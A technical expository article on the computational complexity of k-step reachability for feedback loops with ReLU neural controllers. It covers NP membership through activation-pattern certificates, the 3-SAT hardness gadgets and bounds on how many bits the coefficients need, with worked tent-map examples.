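# The Complexity of Bounded-Horizon Reachability for ReLU Feedback Loops

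## The feedback loop, the reachability question and how its size is measured

A feedback loop steers a system by repeatedly measuring its state, computing a control input from that state, and applying the input until the next measurement. In adaptive cruise control, the state holds the position, speed and acceleration of two cars, and the control input is an acceleration command that a computer updates ten times a second. Engineers call the system under control the plant and the rule that computes the input the controller. They increasingly train a neural network as the controller, but training doesn't guarantee how it will behave in states that nobody tried. They therefore ask a reachability question, which is whether any allowed starting state leads to a forbidden one, such as a collision, within a given number of steps.

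For networks built from rectified linear units and plants that follow affine rules, an algorithm can always answer this question exactly. The amount of computation required depends on the number of steps, the number of state variables, the size of the network and, less obviously, the notation used to write the number of steps.

### The loop

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies the ReLU to the result. The controller, written π, consists of layers of such neurons followed by a last layer that computes weighted sums without a ReLU. Each layer takes the outputs of the one before as its inputs.

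Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, pair a controller of this kind with a plant whose next state is Ax + Bu + c, where x is the vector of state variables, u is the control input, A and B are matrices and c is a constant vector. (They also let A, B and c change over time.) Putting u = π(x) gives the closed-loop map

F(x) = Ax + Bπ(x) + c,

which takes the state at one step to the state at the next. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, gave such systems the name in their title.

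The form also covers controllers whose output y must stay between a lower bound l and an upper bound h, as real actuators often require. Hu and colleagues add two layers of ReLUs, computing v = ReLU(y − l) + l to enforce the lower bound and then h − ReLU(h − v) to enforce the upper one. The plant may also be piecewise affine, meaning that finitely many polyhedra divide up its states and inputs, and each polyhedron has its own A, B and c. If the pieces agree along their borders, a ReLU network can express the plant too, because *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) shows that every continuous piecewise-affine function can be computed by such a network. The whole map F is then a ReLU network.

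A very small loop already shows most of the relevant behavior. It has one state variable x between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2).

Up to x = 1/2, only the first neuron contributes and T(x) = 2x. Beyond 1/2, the second neuron also contributes and T(x) = 2 − 2x. The graph is a tent with its peak at height 1, hence the name tent map. In the notation above, A = 0, B = 1, c = 0 and π = T. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that T maps [0,1] into itself, so the output of one copy is a valid input to the next, which makes the map convenient to iterate.

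### The question

An instance of k-step reachability consists of the map F, a horizon k, an initial region and a target region. All its numbers are rational, so it has a finite description. Both regions are polyhedra, meaning solution sets of finitely many linear inequalities. They are usually boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable. The question is whether, for some t ≤ k, t applications of F take some state x₀ in the initial region into the target region.

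In a variant of the problem, the target must be reached after exactly k steps rather than within k, and the answer can differ. For example, if the tent map starts anywhere in [0.1, 0.11] and the target is [0.85, 0.9], the states reachable after one, two and three steps fill the intervals [0.2, 0.22], [0.4, 0.44] and [0.8, 0.88], the last of which overlaps the target. One step later the interval is [0.24, 0.4], so the target is reachable within four steps but not after exactly four. An "exactly k" question becomes a "within k" question if we add a state variable that starts at 0 and grows by 1 at every step, and require it to equal k in the target. A "within k" question can be split into k + 1 "exactly t" questions, one for each t from 0 to k, which is feasible for k = 50 but not for astronomically large k.

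The same example shows why it matters whether the loop starts from a point or from a region. From the single state 0.1, the tent map visits 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and then alternates between 0.4 and 0.8 forever, so it never enters [0.85, 0.9]. Starting states of 0.10625 and above do enter it at the third step. For a single starting point, an algorithm need only run the loop and check whether it enters the target, but a region contains infinitely many starting points, and running the loop from any number of samples can miss those that reach the target.

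Safety is the complement of reachability. A loop is safe for k steps if no initial state leads to the forbidden region within k steps. One bad initial state is enough to disprove safety, but a proof must cover every initial state. Hu and colleagues, like Everett and colleagues, also require every trajectory to end in a goal region at the last step. If the goal is a polyhedron, this requirement can also be checked by reachability, because a trajectory misses the goal only if its final state violates at least one of the goal's inequalities. It is therefore enough to test, for each inequality, whether a state that violates it is reachable after exactly k steps.

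Without a horizon, the question is undecidable. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* by making a ReLU loop simulate a two-counter machine, a simple model of computation whose halting problem no algorithm can solve. Their loop needs only three inputs and outputs, six hidden layers, one starting point and a trivial plant whose next state is the controller's output.

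### Four measures of size

The size of an instance is measured by four numbers: the horizon k; the state dimension d, which is the number of real variables passed from one step to the next; the neuron count s, which is the number of ReLUs the loop evaluates in one step, however they are arranged in layers; and the bit-size of the data. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, measure a network by the total length of its rational entries, with each numerator and denominator written in binary. The weight 3/8, for example, takes two bits for the 3 and four for the 8. A more precise weight takes more bits, and exact arithmetic must keep all of them.

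For a sense of scale, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the 12 benchmarks of a yearly competition between tools that verify such loops. Five of them have these dimensions:

| Benchmark | State variables (d) | Neurons per step | Control steps (k) | Neurons over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | 4 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
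| Robot navigation | 4 | 128 | 30 | 3,840 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | 9,600 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 50 | 25,000 |

Only VerticalCAS has a plant with affine updates, once one fixes the pilot's response to each advisory. The other plants contain air drag or trigonometric functions, and the quadrotor's controller uses smooth sigmoid neurons instead of ReLUs. For VerticalCAS, s can also depend on how one counts the ReLUs. It has nine networks of 100 ReLUs each, and the previous advisory determines which one runs. A single map F containing all nine would have 900 ReLUs, plus some logic to switch between them.

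The last column of the table gives the size of the unrolled network, a feed-forward network with ks neurons made by chaining k copies of the closed-loop map so that the output of each is the input of the next. Unrolling turns a question about a loop into a question about a single pass through a network, for which many tools exist. For the "within k" version, one also reads off the intermediate states. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes two ways for tools to compute bounds on the reachable states. They can bound one step at a time and repeat, or bound the whole unrolled network at once. The two methods differ in how much computation they need and how tight the bounds are.

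Along any trajectory, each of the ks neurons is either on, when its input is positive, or off. The list of these on/off values is the activation pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, every ReLU is either the identity or zero, so the state after k steps is an affine function of the starting state. The starting states that share a pattern form a polyhedron, called a linear region. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) found six definitions of this term in common use. Some authors merge neighboring regions on which the network computes the same affine function. According to *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), counting by patterns never gives the smaller number, and the two counts are close for generic weights.

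There are usually far fewer than 2^(ks) patterns, but the tent map T shows that their number can grow exponentially in k. T stretches the left half of [0,1] over the whole interval, and does the same with the right half in mirror image. The graph of k + 1 steps therefore consists of two copies of the graph of k steps, each squeezed to half its width, with the second reversed. (*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) calls T the mirror map for this reason.) One step has two affine pieces, two steps have four, and k steps have 2^k. At k = 20, the unrolled network has 40 neurons and computes a function with 1,048,576 pieces. More generally, *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* constructs chains of k maps, each with p + 1 pieces, whose composition has (p + 1)^k pieces.

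Reachability for the tent map can be decided quickly, even though the graph has a million pieces after twenty steps. The calculation above moved the interval [0.1, 0.11] forward without using the pieces. Each step evaluates T at the two endpoints and, when the interval contains 1/2, at 1/2 as well. Continuing gives [0.48, 0.8] after five steps, [0.4, 1] after six and all of [0,1] from the seventh step on. Twenty steps take at most sixty evaluations of T. A large number of pieces slows down a method that visits them all, but a proof that a question is hard has to rule out every shortcut, and moving intervals forward is a good shortcut when there is a single state variable.

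### Writing the horizon in unary or in binary

Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, and the horizon is part of the input. A loop that runs for an hour at 100 steps a second has horizon k = 360,000. Writing k takes 360,000 marks in unary but only 19 bits in binary, because 360,000 lies between 2^18 = 262,144 and 2^19 = 524,288.

Ignoring the growth of the numbers, a program that simulates the loop step by step does work roughly proportional to k. The same program therefore runs in linear time when input size is measured with k in unary, but in exponential time when k is in binary, because each extra bit can double the number of steps. A 64-bit horizon fits on one line, yet at 100 steps a second it can cover more than five billion years.

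Unary is the natural convention for horizons like those in the table, where an engineer expects to compute every step. It also matches the unrolled network, which has polynomial size when k is in unary and exponential size when k is in binary. The binary convention raises the harder question of whether a method can reach step k without going through the steps before it.

### The complexity classes

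Each class below contains the problems that one can solve within a given resource limit. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

P contains the problems that an algorithm solves in time polynomial in the input length. Following one starting point for k steps, with k in unary, is in P. Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016), in *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability*, observe that going from one point to another is even P-complete for piecewise-affine maps. (For P itself, hardness uses a more restricted kind of translation.)

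NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have a certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. For reachability from a region, the obvious certificate is a starting state that leads to the target. Bazille and colleagues proved that this question is NP-complete for continuous piecewise-affine maps in two or more dimensions when k is written in unary, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) has the corresponding theorem for a single pass through a ReLU network. The class coNP contains the problems whose no-answers have such a certificate. Safety is in coNP because a starting state that leads to a violation certifies that the loop is unsafe.

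PSPACE allows any amount of time but only a polynomial amount of memory. Bazille and colleagues give an example close to how real computers work. The state is rounded down to n binary digits after every step, n is written in unary, and there is no horizon. The state can then take only finitely many values, and the reachability question is PSPACE-complete.

EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in time 2^q, where q is a polynomial in the input length, and NEXPTIME contains those whose yes-answers have certificates that one can check in that much time. With k in binary, following one given starting point is in EXPTIME. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that finding a starting point in a region is NEXPTIME-complete for ReLU loops, even with only four state variables. Each class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME, NEXPTIME contains the one before it, and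 classical theorems prove that P differs from EXPTIME and NP from NEXPTIME.

These classes measure the whole input by a single length n. Parameterized complexity also tracks one quantity p, such as the state dimension, to study how hard a problem is when p is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time f(p) times a polynomial in n whose degree does not depend on p. The function f may be enormous. With k in unary, reachability is FPT in the total number of neurons ks, because an algorithm can go through all 2^(ks) activation patterns and solve a few systems of linear inequalities for each, which takes polynomial time per pattern.

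XP is the weaker guarantee that the running time is polynomial for each fixed value of p, with a degree that may rise with p. For example, an algorithm that takes n^d steps meets this guarantee for the parameter d. At n = 1,000, it needs a million steps for two state variables and 10^36 for the quadrotor's twelve. W-hardness is the standard evidence that a problem is not FPT, much as NP-hardness is evidence that it is not in P. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) analyzes ReLU networks in these terms, with the input dimension as one of its parameters. If reachability for a feedback loop were W-hard in d, the exponent of n would have to keep growing with the number of state variables, unless a widely held conjecture is false.

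## Why a horizon written in unary keeps the problem in NP

The activation pattern of the trajectory is a safer certificate for reachability than the obvious one, a starting state that leads to the target. The pattern takes at most ks bits, while the starting state is a list of real numbers with no obvious limit on how many digits they need.

### Guess the pattern, then solve a linear program

A linear program is a system of linear equations and inequalities over real variables, and algorithms can decide in polynomial time whether it has a solution. To check k-step reachability, guess the step t ≤ k at which the trajectory enters the target, and guess for each of the first t steps which ReLUs are on. ("Guess" is the usual shorthand for receiving the certificate from outside, since NP limits only the work of checking it.) Then write a linear program whose variables are the states x₀, x₁, …,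 x_t and the output y of every neuron at every step, with these constraints:

- x₀ lies in the initial region and x_t in the target region.
- If z is the input of a neuron (its weighted sum plus bias), then z ≥ 0 and y = z where the guess is "on", and z ≤ 0 and y = 0 where it is "off".
- Each next state is x_{j+1} = Ax_j + Bu_j + c, where u_j is the control input that the last layer computes from the neuron outputs at step j.

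The second group of constraints forces y = ReLU(z), so every solution is a trajectory into the target. Conversely, every trajectory into the target solves the program for the pattern it follows. (If z = 0, either guess satisfies the constraints and gives y = 0.) The target is therefore reachable exactly when at least one pattern has a feasible program.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) gives this proof for a single pass through a network, and unrolling extends it to feedback loops. The proof also works for piecewise-affine plants if the certificate specifies which polyhedron contains the state and input at each step.

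The tent map illustrates the procedure. It can be written as T(x) = 2p − 4q, with two neurons p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 1/2). Let the starting state x₀ be anywhere in [0,1] and the target be T³(x₀) ≥ 0.9. Suppose we guess that p is on and q is off at all three steps, which keeps the trajectory on the left branch of the tent. The constraints for step j are then 0 ≤ x_j ≤ 1/2 and x_{j+1} = 2x_j, so x₁ = 2x₀, x₂ = 4x₀ and x₃ = 8x₀. The tightest upper limit is x₂ ≤ 1/2, which gives x₀ ≤ 0.125, and the target requires 8x₀ ≥ 0.9, which gives x₀ ≥ 0.1125. The program is therefore feasible, and its solutions are the starting states with 0.1125 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.125. If q is on at the third step instead, then x₃ = 2 − 8x₀ and the solutions are 0.125 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.1375, on the other side of the peak of T³ at x₀ = 0.125.

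One feasible pattern is enough to prove a yes-answer, but proving a no-answer requires showing that every pattern is infeasible. Suppose the loop may start only in [0.1, 0.11]. The left-branch program now requires both x₀ ≤ 0.11 and x₀ ≥ 0.1125, so it is infeasible. This rules out one of the 2⁶ = 64 patterns. The other 63 are also infeasible because every trajectory from this interval stays on the left branch for its first three steps, but showing this takes a separate argument about the tent map. For loops in general, nobody knows a short certificate that all 2^(ks) programs are infeasible.

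Writing k in unary keeps the certificate's size polynomial in the length of the input. For a loop with an affine plant and the dimensions of the cruise control benchmark (d = 6, s = 100, k = 50), the pattern has 5,000 bits. The linear program has 5,000 variables for the neurons and 306 for the states, and its coefficients are those of F, copied 50 times. The pattern and the linear program both grow in proportion to k, so they stay polynomial in size when the input contains k marks. If k is written in binary, both can be exponentially longer than the input, and checking the certificate no longer takes polynomial time.

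### The gap in the earlier proof

In 2017, Katz and colleagues gave the first proof that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete, in the paper that introduced the verification tool Reluplex. To show membership in NP, they guessed an input, ran the network on it and checked the output. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that this proof is missing a step. Running the network takes time polynomial in the length of the guessed input, but the proof doesn't bound that length, so it doesn't exclude a network that reaches its target only from inputs with exponentially many digits. They added that without any bound, a computer can't even carry out the step of guessing a real number.

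The tent map shows that the number of digits can grow with the horizon. T^k(x) = 1 holds only when x is an odd multiple of 1/2^k, so every starting state that reaches 1 after exactly k steps has k binary digits after the point. When k is written in unary, this number is polynomial in the input size. To keep the original certificate, one would have to show that no loop requires starting states with many more digits.

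Sälzer and Lange first repaired the proof by changing the certificate from an input to a pattern. In 2021 they knew of no argument that bounded the length of the inputs. The final version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), derives one from the repaired proof. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. This is because some solution is determined by the constraints it satisfies with equality, and Cramer's rule expresses each of its coordinates as a ratio of determinants of the coefficients. The program for a feasible pattern is short, so it has a short solution, which contains a short starting state. An input can therefore serve as the certificate, as Katz and colleagues proposed, although the proof uses patterns.

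Bazille and colleagues had already addressed this point for iterated piecewise-affine maps. Their certificate lists the step t and the region that the trajectory visits at each step before t. They then eliminate the intermediate states to get inequalities in x₀ alone. This multiplies up to k matrices together, so they also need to bound how fast the coefficients grow. Their theorem doesn't directly cover ReLU loops, because their input lists every affine piece of the map, and a ReLU network can have exponentially many. An activation pattern identifies a piece by the state of each neuron, so the list isn't needed.

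### The same search as a mixed-integer program

Verification tools rarely go through the patterns one at a time. Many of them hand the whole search to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must take integer values. Here the integer variables are the on/off values themselves. Suppose that the input z of a neuron always lies between a lower bound l ≤ 0 and an upper bound u ≥ 0. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, write y = ReLU(z) as four inequalities with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

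y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

With δ = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z this gives y = z, and y ≥ 0 then forces z ≥ 0. The third inequality becomes y ≤ u, which holds anyway. With δ = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0 and z ≤ 0. The last becomes y ≤ z − l, which also holds anyway. Each value of δ thus enforces one case of the ReLU and makes the constraint for the other case vacuous. This is called a big-M encoding after the large constants, traditionally written M, that switch the constraints on and off, which here are −l and u.

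For the neuron q of the tent map, z = x − 1/2 lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and the four inequalities are q ≥ 0, q ≥ x − 1/2, q ≤ δ/2 and q ≤ x − δ/2. The neuron p needs no δ, because its input x is never negative and so p = x. Three steps of the tent map therefore need three binary variables, although the unrolled network has six neurons. In general there are at most ks binary variables, and only undecided neurons, which the computed bounds allow to be either on or off, need one. If the loop starts in [0.1, 0.11], the bounds on x₀, x₁ and x₂ all stay below 1/2, so every q is off, no binary variables remain, and the problem is an ordinary linear program.

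Solvers usually begin by letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxation replaces the graph of the ReLU with the triangle whose corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) in the (z, y) plane. If the relaxed program is infeasible, so is the original, and a single linear program has ruled out every pattern. Otherwise the solver may pick a δ with a fractional value, set it to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another, and continue with each. Tighter bounds l and u shrink the triangle and make the solver more likely to finish early.

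Like the unrolled network, the k-step encoding chains together k copies of its one-step version. Akintunde and colleagues applied it to a version of VerticalCAS that includes all nine networks and three possible pilot accelerations. The one-step program had 2,996 variables and 3,190 constraints, and the six-step program had 17,951 and 22,116. Each further step added 2,991 variables. Writing down the problem for a longer horizon therefore takes little extra work, and any steeper growth must come from solving it.

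Deciding whether a mixed-integer program is feasible is NP-complete, so this translation could give a quicker proof of membership when the inputs are bounded. Sälzer and Lange explain that it doesn't cover every case, because the constants l and u exist only for bounded inputs and an initial region may be an unbounded polyhedron. The pattern certificate has no such restriction. For loops that start in a box, the constants exist, but the bounds can widen at every step, and one must still check that they don't become too long to write.

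### Why one step is already hard

The search over patterns is exponential in the worst case, and a reduction from 3-SAT shows that no polynomial-time method can replace it unless P = NP. An instance of 3-SAT is a formula such as

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃),

in which every clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes all the clauses true, and this is a standard NP-complete problem. The reduction turns the formula into a network that has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Katz and colleagues built it from small subnetworks called gadgets, and Sälzer and Lange corrected one of them. In the corrected form they are:

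| Gadget | What it computes | Property |
|---|---|---|
| not | 1 − x | swaps 0 and 1 |
| or | 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) | for inputs 0 and 1: 0 if all three are 0, otherwise 1 |
| and | the sum of its m inputs | for inputs 0 and 1: equals m only if all are 1 |
| bool | ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2 | equals 0 only if x is 0 or 1 |

Each clause gets an "or" gadget, with "not" gadgets in front of its negated variables, and an "and" gadget adds up the outputs of the "or" gadgets. In the example, setting X₀ to true and the other three variables to false gives 1 for every clause. The total is 3, so the formula is satisfiable. If X₂ is also true, all three inputs to the second clause's "or" gadget are 0, so it outputs 0 and the total is 2.

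The reduction needs the "bool" gadget because inputs are real numbers. Without it, one could set every input to 1/2, which would make every negated variable 1/2 too. The three inputs of each clause would then add up to 3/2, and every "or" gadget would output 1 for any formula. No polyhedron can exclude such inputs while keeping all combinations of 0 and 1, because a polyhedron that contains two points also contains the line segment between them. The reduction therefore attaches a "bool" gadget to each input and requires its output to be 0. The gadget computes −x below 1/2 and x − 1 from 1/2 up, so its output is 0 only when x is 0 or 1.

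Katz and colleagues had used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small ε and required the result to lie between 0 and ε, intending to confine x to within ε of 0 or 1. But both terms are 0 at x = 1/2, and Sälzer and Lange note that every x in [0,1] passes the test. With that gadget, setting every input to 1/2 would make every formula look satisfiable. Katz and colleagues repaired this half of their proof slightly differently in an extended version of their paper, but left the gap in the membership argument.

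For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the corrected network has n inputs and n + 1 outputs, which are the n "bool" results and the total. Adding one state variable that the network ignores makes the dimensions match, so the outputs can serve as the next state of a feedback loop. The added variable starts at 0, and the other n start anywhere in [0,1]. The target is the single point where the first n coordinates are 0 and the last is m. The loop reaches this point within one step exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

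The gadgets also contain neurons that output a weighted sum without applying a ReLU. Two ReLUs can replace each of these neurons, because v = ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) for every number v, so the hardness also holds for networks made entirely of ReLUs. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) uses the same identity in a small network that computes the maximum of x₁ and x₂ as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

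### Restrictions that don't help

One might hope that the networks in the reduction are unusually complicated, so that simpler ones would be easy to verify. Sälzer and Lange tried several restrictions, and the problem stayed NP-hard under each. A single hidden layer with a single output is enough. For inputs in [0,1], their network computes

y = Σᵢ |xᵢ − 1/2| − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − ℓⱼ),

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses, and ℓⱼ is the sum of the three inputs of clause j after negation. (Two ReLUs make up each absolute value.) The first sum is at most n/2 and reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum can only lower the result, and for such inputs it subtracts 1 for each false clause. So y = n/2 is attainable exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The example formula needs only eleven ReLUs and the target y = 2.

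Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, describe the case of one hidden layer and one output as previously open, although this construction had already settled it for inputs in a box. Their new result is that the shape of the input region doesn't matter. They start from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the vertices of a graph with positive or negative integer edge weights can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input xᵢ for each vertex i and outputs the sum of w|xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges, where w is the weight of the edge between i and j. If the inputs are 1 in one group and 0 in the other, the output is the weight of the split, and the proof shows that the output can be positive somewhere only if some split has positive weight.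 Since the network has no biases, scaling all inputs by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor. A positive output anywhere therefore implies one arbitrarily close to the origin, and suitable biases move the origin to any chosen point. Deciding whether the output can be positive is thus NP-hard for every input region with an interior, however small, so shrinking the set of starting states doesn't by itself bring the question into P.

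Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard even when all weights and biases come from the set {−c, 0, d}, for any positive rational numbers c and d. With c = d = 1, the gadget that recognizes truth values becomes 1 − |x|, which is 0 only at 1 and −1, so these two numbers represent true and false. Rounding every weight to −1, 0 or 1 to save memory therefore doesn't guarantee easier verification. The problem stays hard even without the value 0 if the initial region may relate inputs to each other, for instance by requiring one to be the negative of another. It also remains hard when every neuron has at most two inputs with nonzero weight.

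### Bounded safety, and what the horizon adds

Akintunde and colleagues prove that deciding safety for k steps is coNP-complete for feedback loops with ReLU controllers and piecewise-linear plants. (Properties that mix "some trajectory" with "all trajectories" are harder.) At each step their plants can move to any of finitely many next states, so a certificate of unsafety also includes the choice made at each step. The upper bound depends on their assumption, stated in a footnote, that k is written in unary, because the certificate contains a path with up to k steps.

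The same method applies to deciding whether every trajectory enters a goal region within k steps. Bazille and colleagues proved that this problem is coNP-complete for continuous piecewise-affine maps in two or more dimensions. A certificate of failure lists the regions visited by a k-step trajectory that avoids the goal at every step.

The lower bound in Akintunde and colleagues' coNP-completeness theorem already holds for one-step properties. Instances with k = 1 are special cases of the general problem, so the general problem is at least as hard, and the pattern certificate keeps it in NP. Reachability is therefore NP-complete for k = 1, for k = 50 and for k as part of the input. In the 3-SAT reduction, a larger formula makes the state and the network larger while the horizon stays at one step, so the reduction does not show how running time grows with the horizon. For a network with s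 neurons, the time could be k · 2^s, which doubles when the horizon doubles, or 2^(ks), which is squared. For 100 neurons and 50 steps, the first number has 32 decimal digits and the second has 1,506.

A single step through a deep network can also simulate many steps of a loop. Bournez and colleagues prove NP-completeness for one pass through a network with at most four neurons per layer by unrolling a loop, so that the network's depth replaces the number of steps. Isolating the horizon's effect on complexity requires fixing the number of state variables or the entire map F, so that the rest of the instance cannot grow.

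## How the numbers grow from step to step

A certificate with few steps can still take exponential time to check if its numbers are exponentially long, because arithmetic takes longer on numbers with more bits. A proof that k-step reachability is in NP must therefore bound the length of the numbers as well as the number of arithmetic operations. For piecewise-affine maps, such a bound exists because each step adds at most a fixed number of bits.

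### What one step adds

Take the loop F(x) = x/2 + c, with a single state variable. After t steps its state is

x_t = x₀/2^t + 2c(1 − 1/2^t).

With c = 1/2 and x₀ = 0, the states are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on. They stay below 1 and change less and less, but the denominator gains a bit at every step and has 51 bits after 50 steps. In the tent map, the coefficients can grow even when the states take few bits to write. The states after 0.1 are only 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, but the pieces of the map's t-step graph have slopes 2^t and −2^t, which take t + 1 bits to write.

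With several state variables, the coefficients after t steps come from a product of matrices. Appending a constant 1 to the state lets a single matrix represent any affine map Ax + b. For x/2 + 1/2, the matrix has rows (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1), and its t-th power has rows (1/2^t, 1 − 1/2^t) and (0, 1).

When two m × m matrices of integers are multiplied, each entry of the result is a sum of m products. The product of an a-bit number and a b-bit number has at most a + b bits, and adding m such products lengthens the result by at most ⌈log₂ m⌉ bits, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Each further multiplication by a matrix with a-bit entries therefore adds at most a + ⌈log₂ m⌉ bits. For example, take the 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are all 3. The entries of its first four powers are 3, 18, 108 and 648, which have 2, 5, 7 and 10 bits, and the rule allows 2, 5, 8 and 11. (A plant that squares its state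 would double the length at every step instead.)

### The bound for a piecewise-affine map

Bazille and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for a whole piecewise-affine map. Let d be the state dimension, r the number of affine pieces, and β the largest number of bits in any numerator or denominator of the map's data. (They write p for r and s(f) for β, which has nothing to do with the neuron count s.) On every piece of the t-step map, the coefficients have at most

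(d + 1)²βrt + (t − 1)⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉

bits. To see why, turn each piece into a matrix with d + 1 rows and columns. The r matrices have r(d + 1)² entries in total. Now write all these entries over one common denominator Q. Since Q is at most the product of all the denominators, it has at most D = (d + 1)²βr bits. The new numerators obey the same limit, because each is at most an old numerator times the denominators of the other entries.

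Whichever pieces a trajectory visits, its t-step map is then a product of t integer matrices, divided by Q^t. By the multiplication rule, the entries of the product have at most tD + (t − 1)⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉ bits, and Q^t has at most tD bits. These bounds hold for every sequence of pieces, even though there may be exponentially many sequences.

For two state variables, 8-bit data, 10 pieces and 50 steps, the bound is 9 · 8 · 10 · 50 + 49 · 2 = 36,098 bits, or about 4.5 kilobytes per coefficient. For 100 steps, it is 72,198 bits. Most of this length comes from putting 90 unrelated fractions over one denominator. If all the entries were multiples of 1/128 with 8-bit numerators, Q would be 128, and the same argument would give 50 · 8 + 49 · 2 = 498 bits. Weights stored in a computer help here because their denominators are all powers of two, so the largest can serve as Q.

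Because r can be exponential in the number of neurons, the argument for a ReLU loop multiplies layers instead of pieces. An activation pattern turns each layer into a matrix by setting the rows of the "off" neurons to zero, so all patterns use the same weights and share one common denominator. If the loop has W weights and biases of at most β bits each, then regardless of the number of pieces, every layer adds at most Wβ + ⌈log₂ m⌉ bits, where m is the size of the largest layer matrix.

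### From short coefficients to a short certificate

The certificate of Bazille and colleagues gives a system of linear inequalities in x₀ alone. The coefficients come from the iterated maps and the borders of the pieces the trajectory visits. By the bound above, the system has polynomial length when k is written in unary.

As in the proof of Sälzer and Lange, a short system that has a solution also has a short one, and a second lemma gives an explicit bound. It rests on a 1994 theorem by Koiran. Suppose a system of linear inequalities has N unknowns and integer coefficients of at most L bits. If it has a solution, then it has a rational one whose numerators and denominators have at most about

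(2N + 1)(L + log₂(2N + 1))

bits. (The lemma as printed has (N + 1)L where its proof gives (2N + 1)L, but both are polynomial.) The number of inequalities does not matter.

Together the two lemmas complete the proof. The algorithm guesses t, the pieces and a starting state of the permitted length, then builds the inequalities and checks whether the state satisfies them. If any starting state reaches the target through the guessed pieces, some state of the permitted length satisfies the inequalities. In the worked example, L is about 36,100 and N is 2, so the starting state needs at most about 181,000 bits (23 kilobytes) per coordinate.

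### Substituting the states or keeping them

This system has only d unknowns because Bazille and colleagues eliminate every later state by substitution. The linear program of Sälzer and Lange keeps the intermediate values as variables. For three steps on the left branch of the tent map, substitution gives x₀ ≤ 1/2, 2x₀ ≤ 1/2, 4x₀ ≤ 1/2 and 8x₀ ≥ 0.9, and the coefficient doubles with each step. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ remain as variables, each step adds the equation x_{j+1} = 2x_j, and no coefficient from the map exceeds 2.

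| | States substituted away | States kept as variables |
|---|---|---|
| Number of unknowns | d | d(t + 1), plus any neuron outputs |
| Longest coefficient | grows in proportion to t | does not grow |
| Length of the whole program | grows in proportion to t² | grows in proportion to t |
| Bound on the starting state in the worked example | about 181,000 bits per coordinate | about 6,500 bits per coordinate |

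The last entry comes from applying the solution bound to the longer program. That program has 51 states with two coordinates each, so N = 102. Each row contains at most three 8-bit fractions, and clearing their denominators gives integers of at most 24 bits. Both programs allow the same starting states, so the smaller bound holds for both, and the larger one is valid but loose.

Keeping the states as variables stops the coefficients from growing, but the numbers in the solution still grow. For example, a starting state from which the tent map reaches 1 after exactly k steps has k binary digits, however one writes the program.

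The mixed-integer program of Akintunde and colleagues also keeps the intermediate variables, but its constants l and u can widen from step to step. Suppose a tool bounds the two neurons of the tent map separately. Starting from x ≤ 1, its upper bounds on the next three states are 2, 4 and 8, although the true state never exceeds 1. After t steps the upper bound is 2^t, which takes t + 1 bits. In general, such bounds come from repeated multiplication by the weights, so they too gain at most a fixed number of bits per layer, and they can become too loose to be useful long before they become too long to write.

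### A horizon of a million steps

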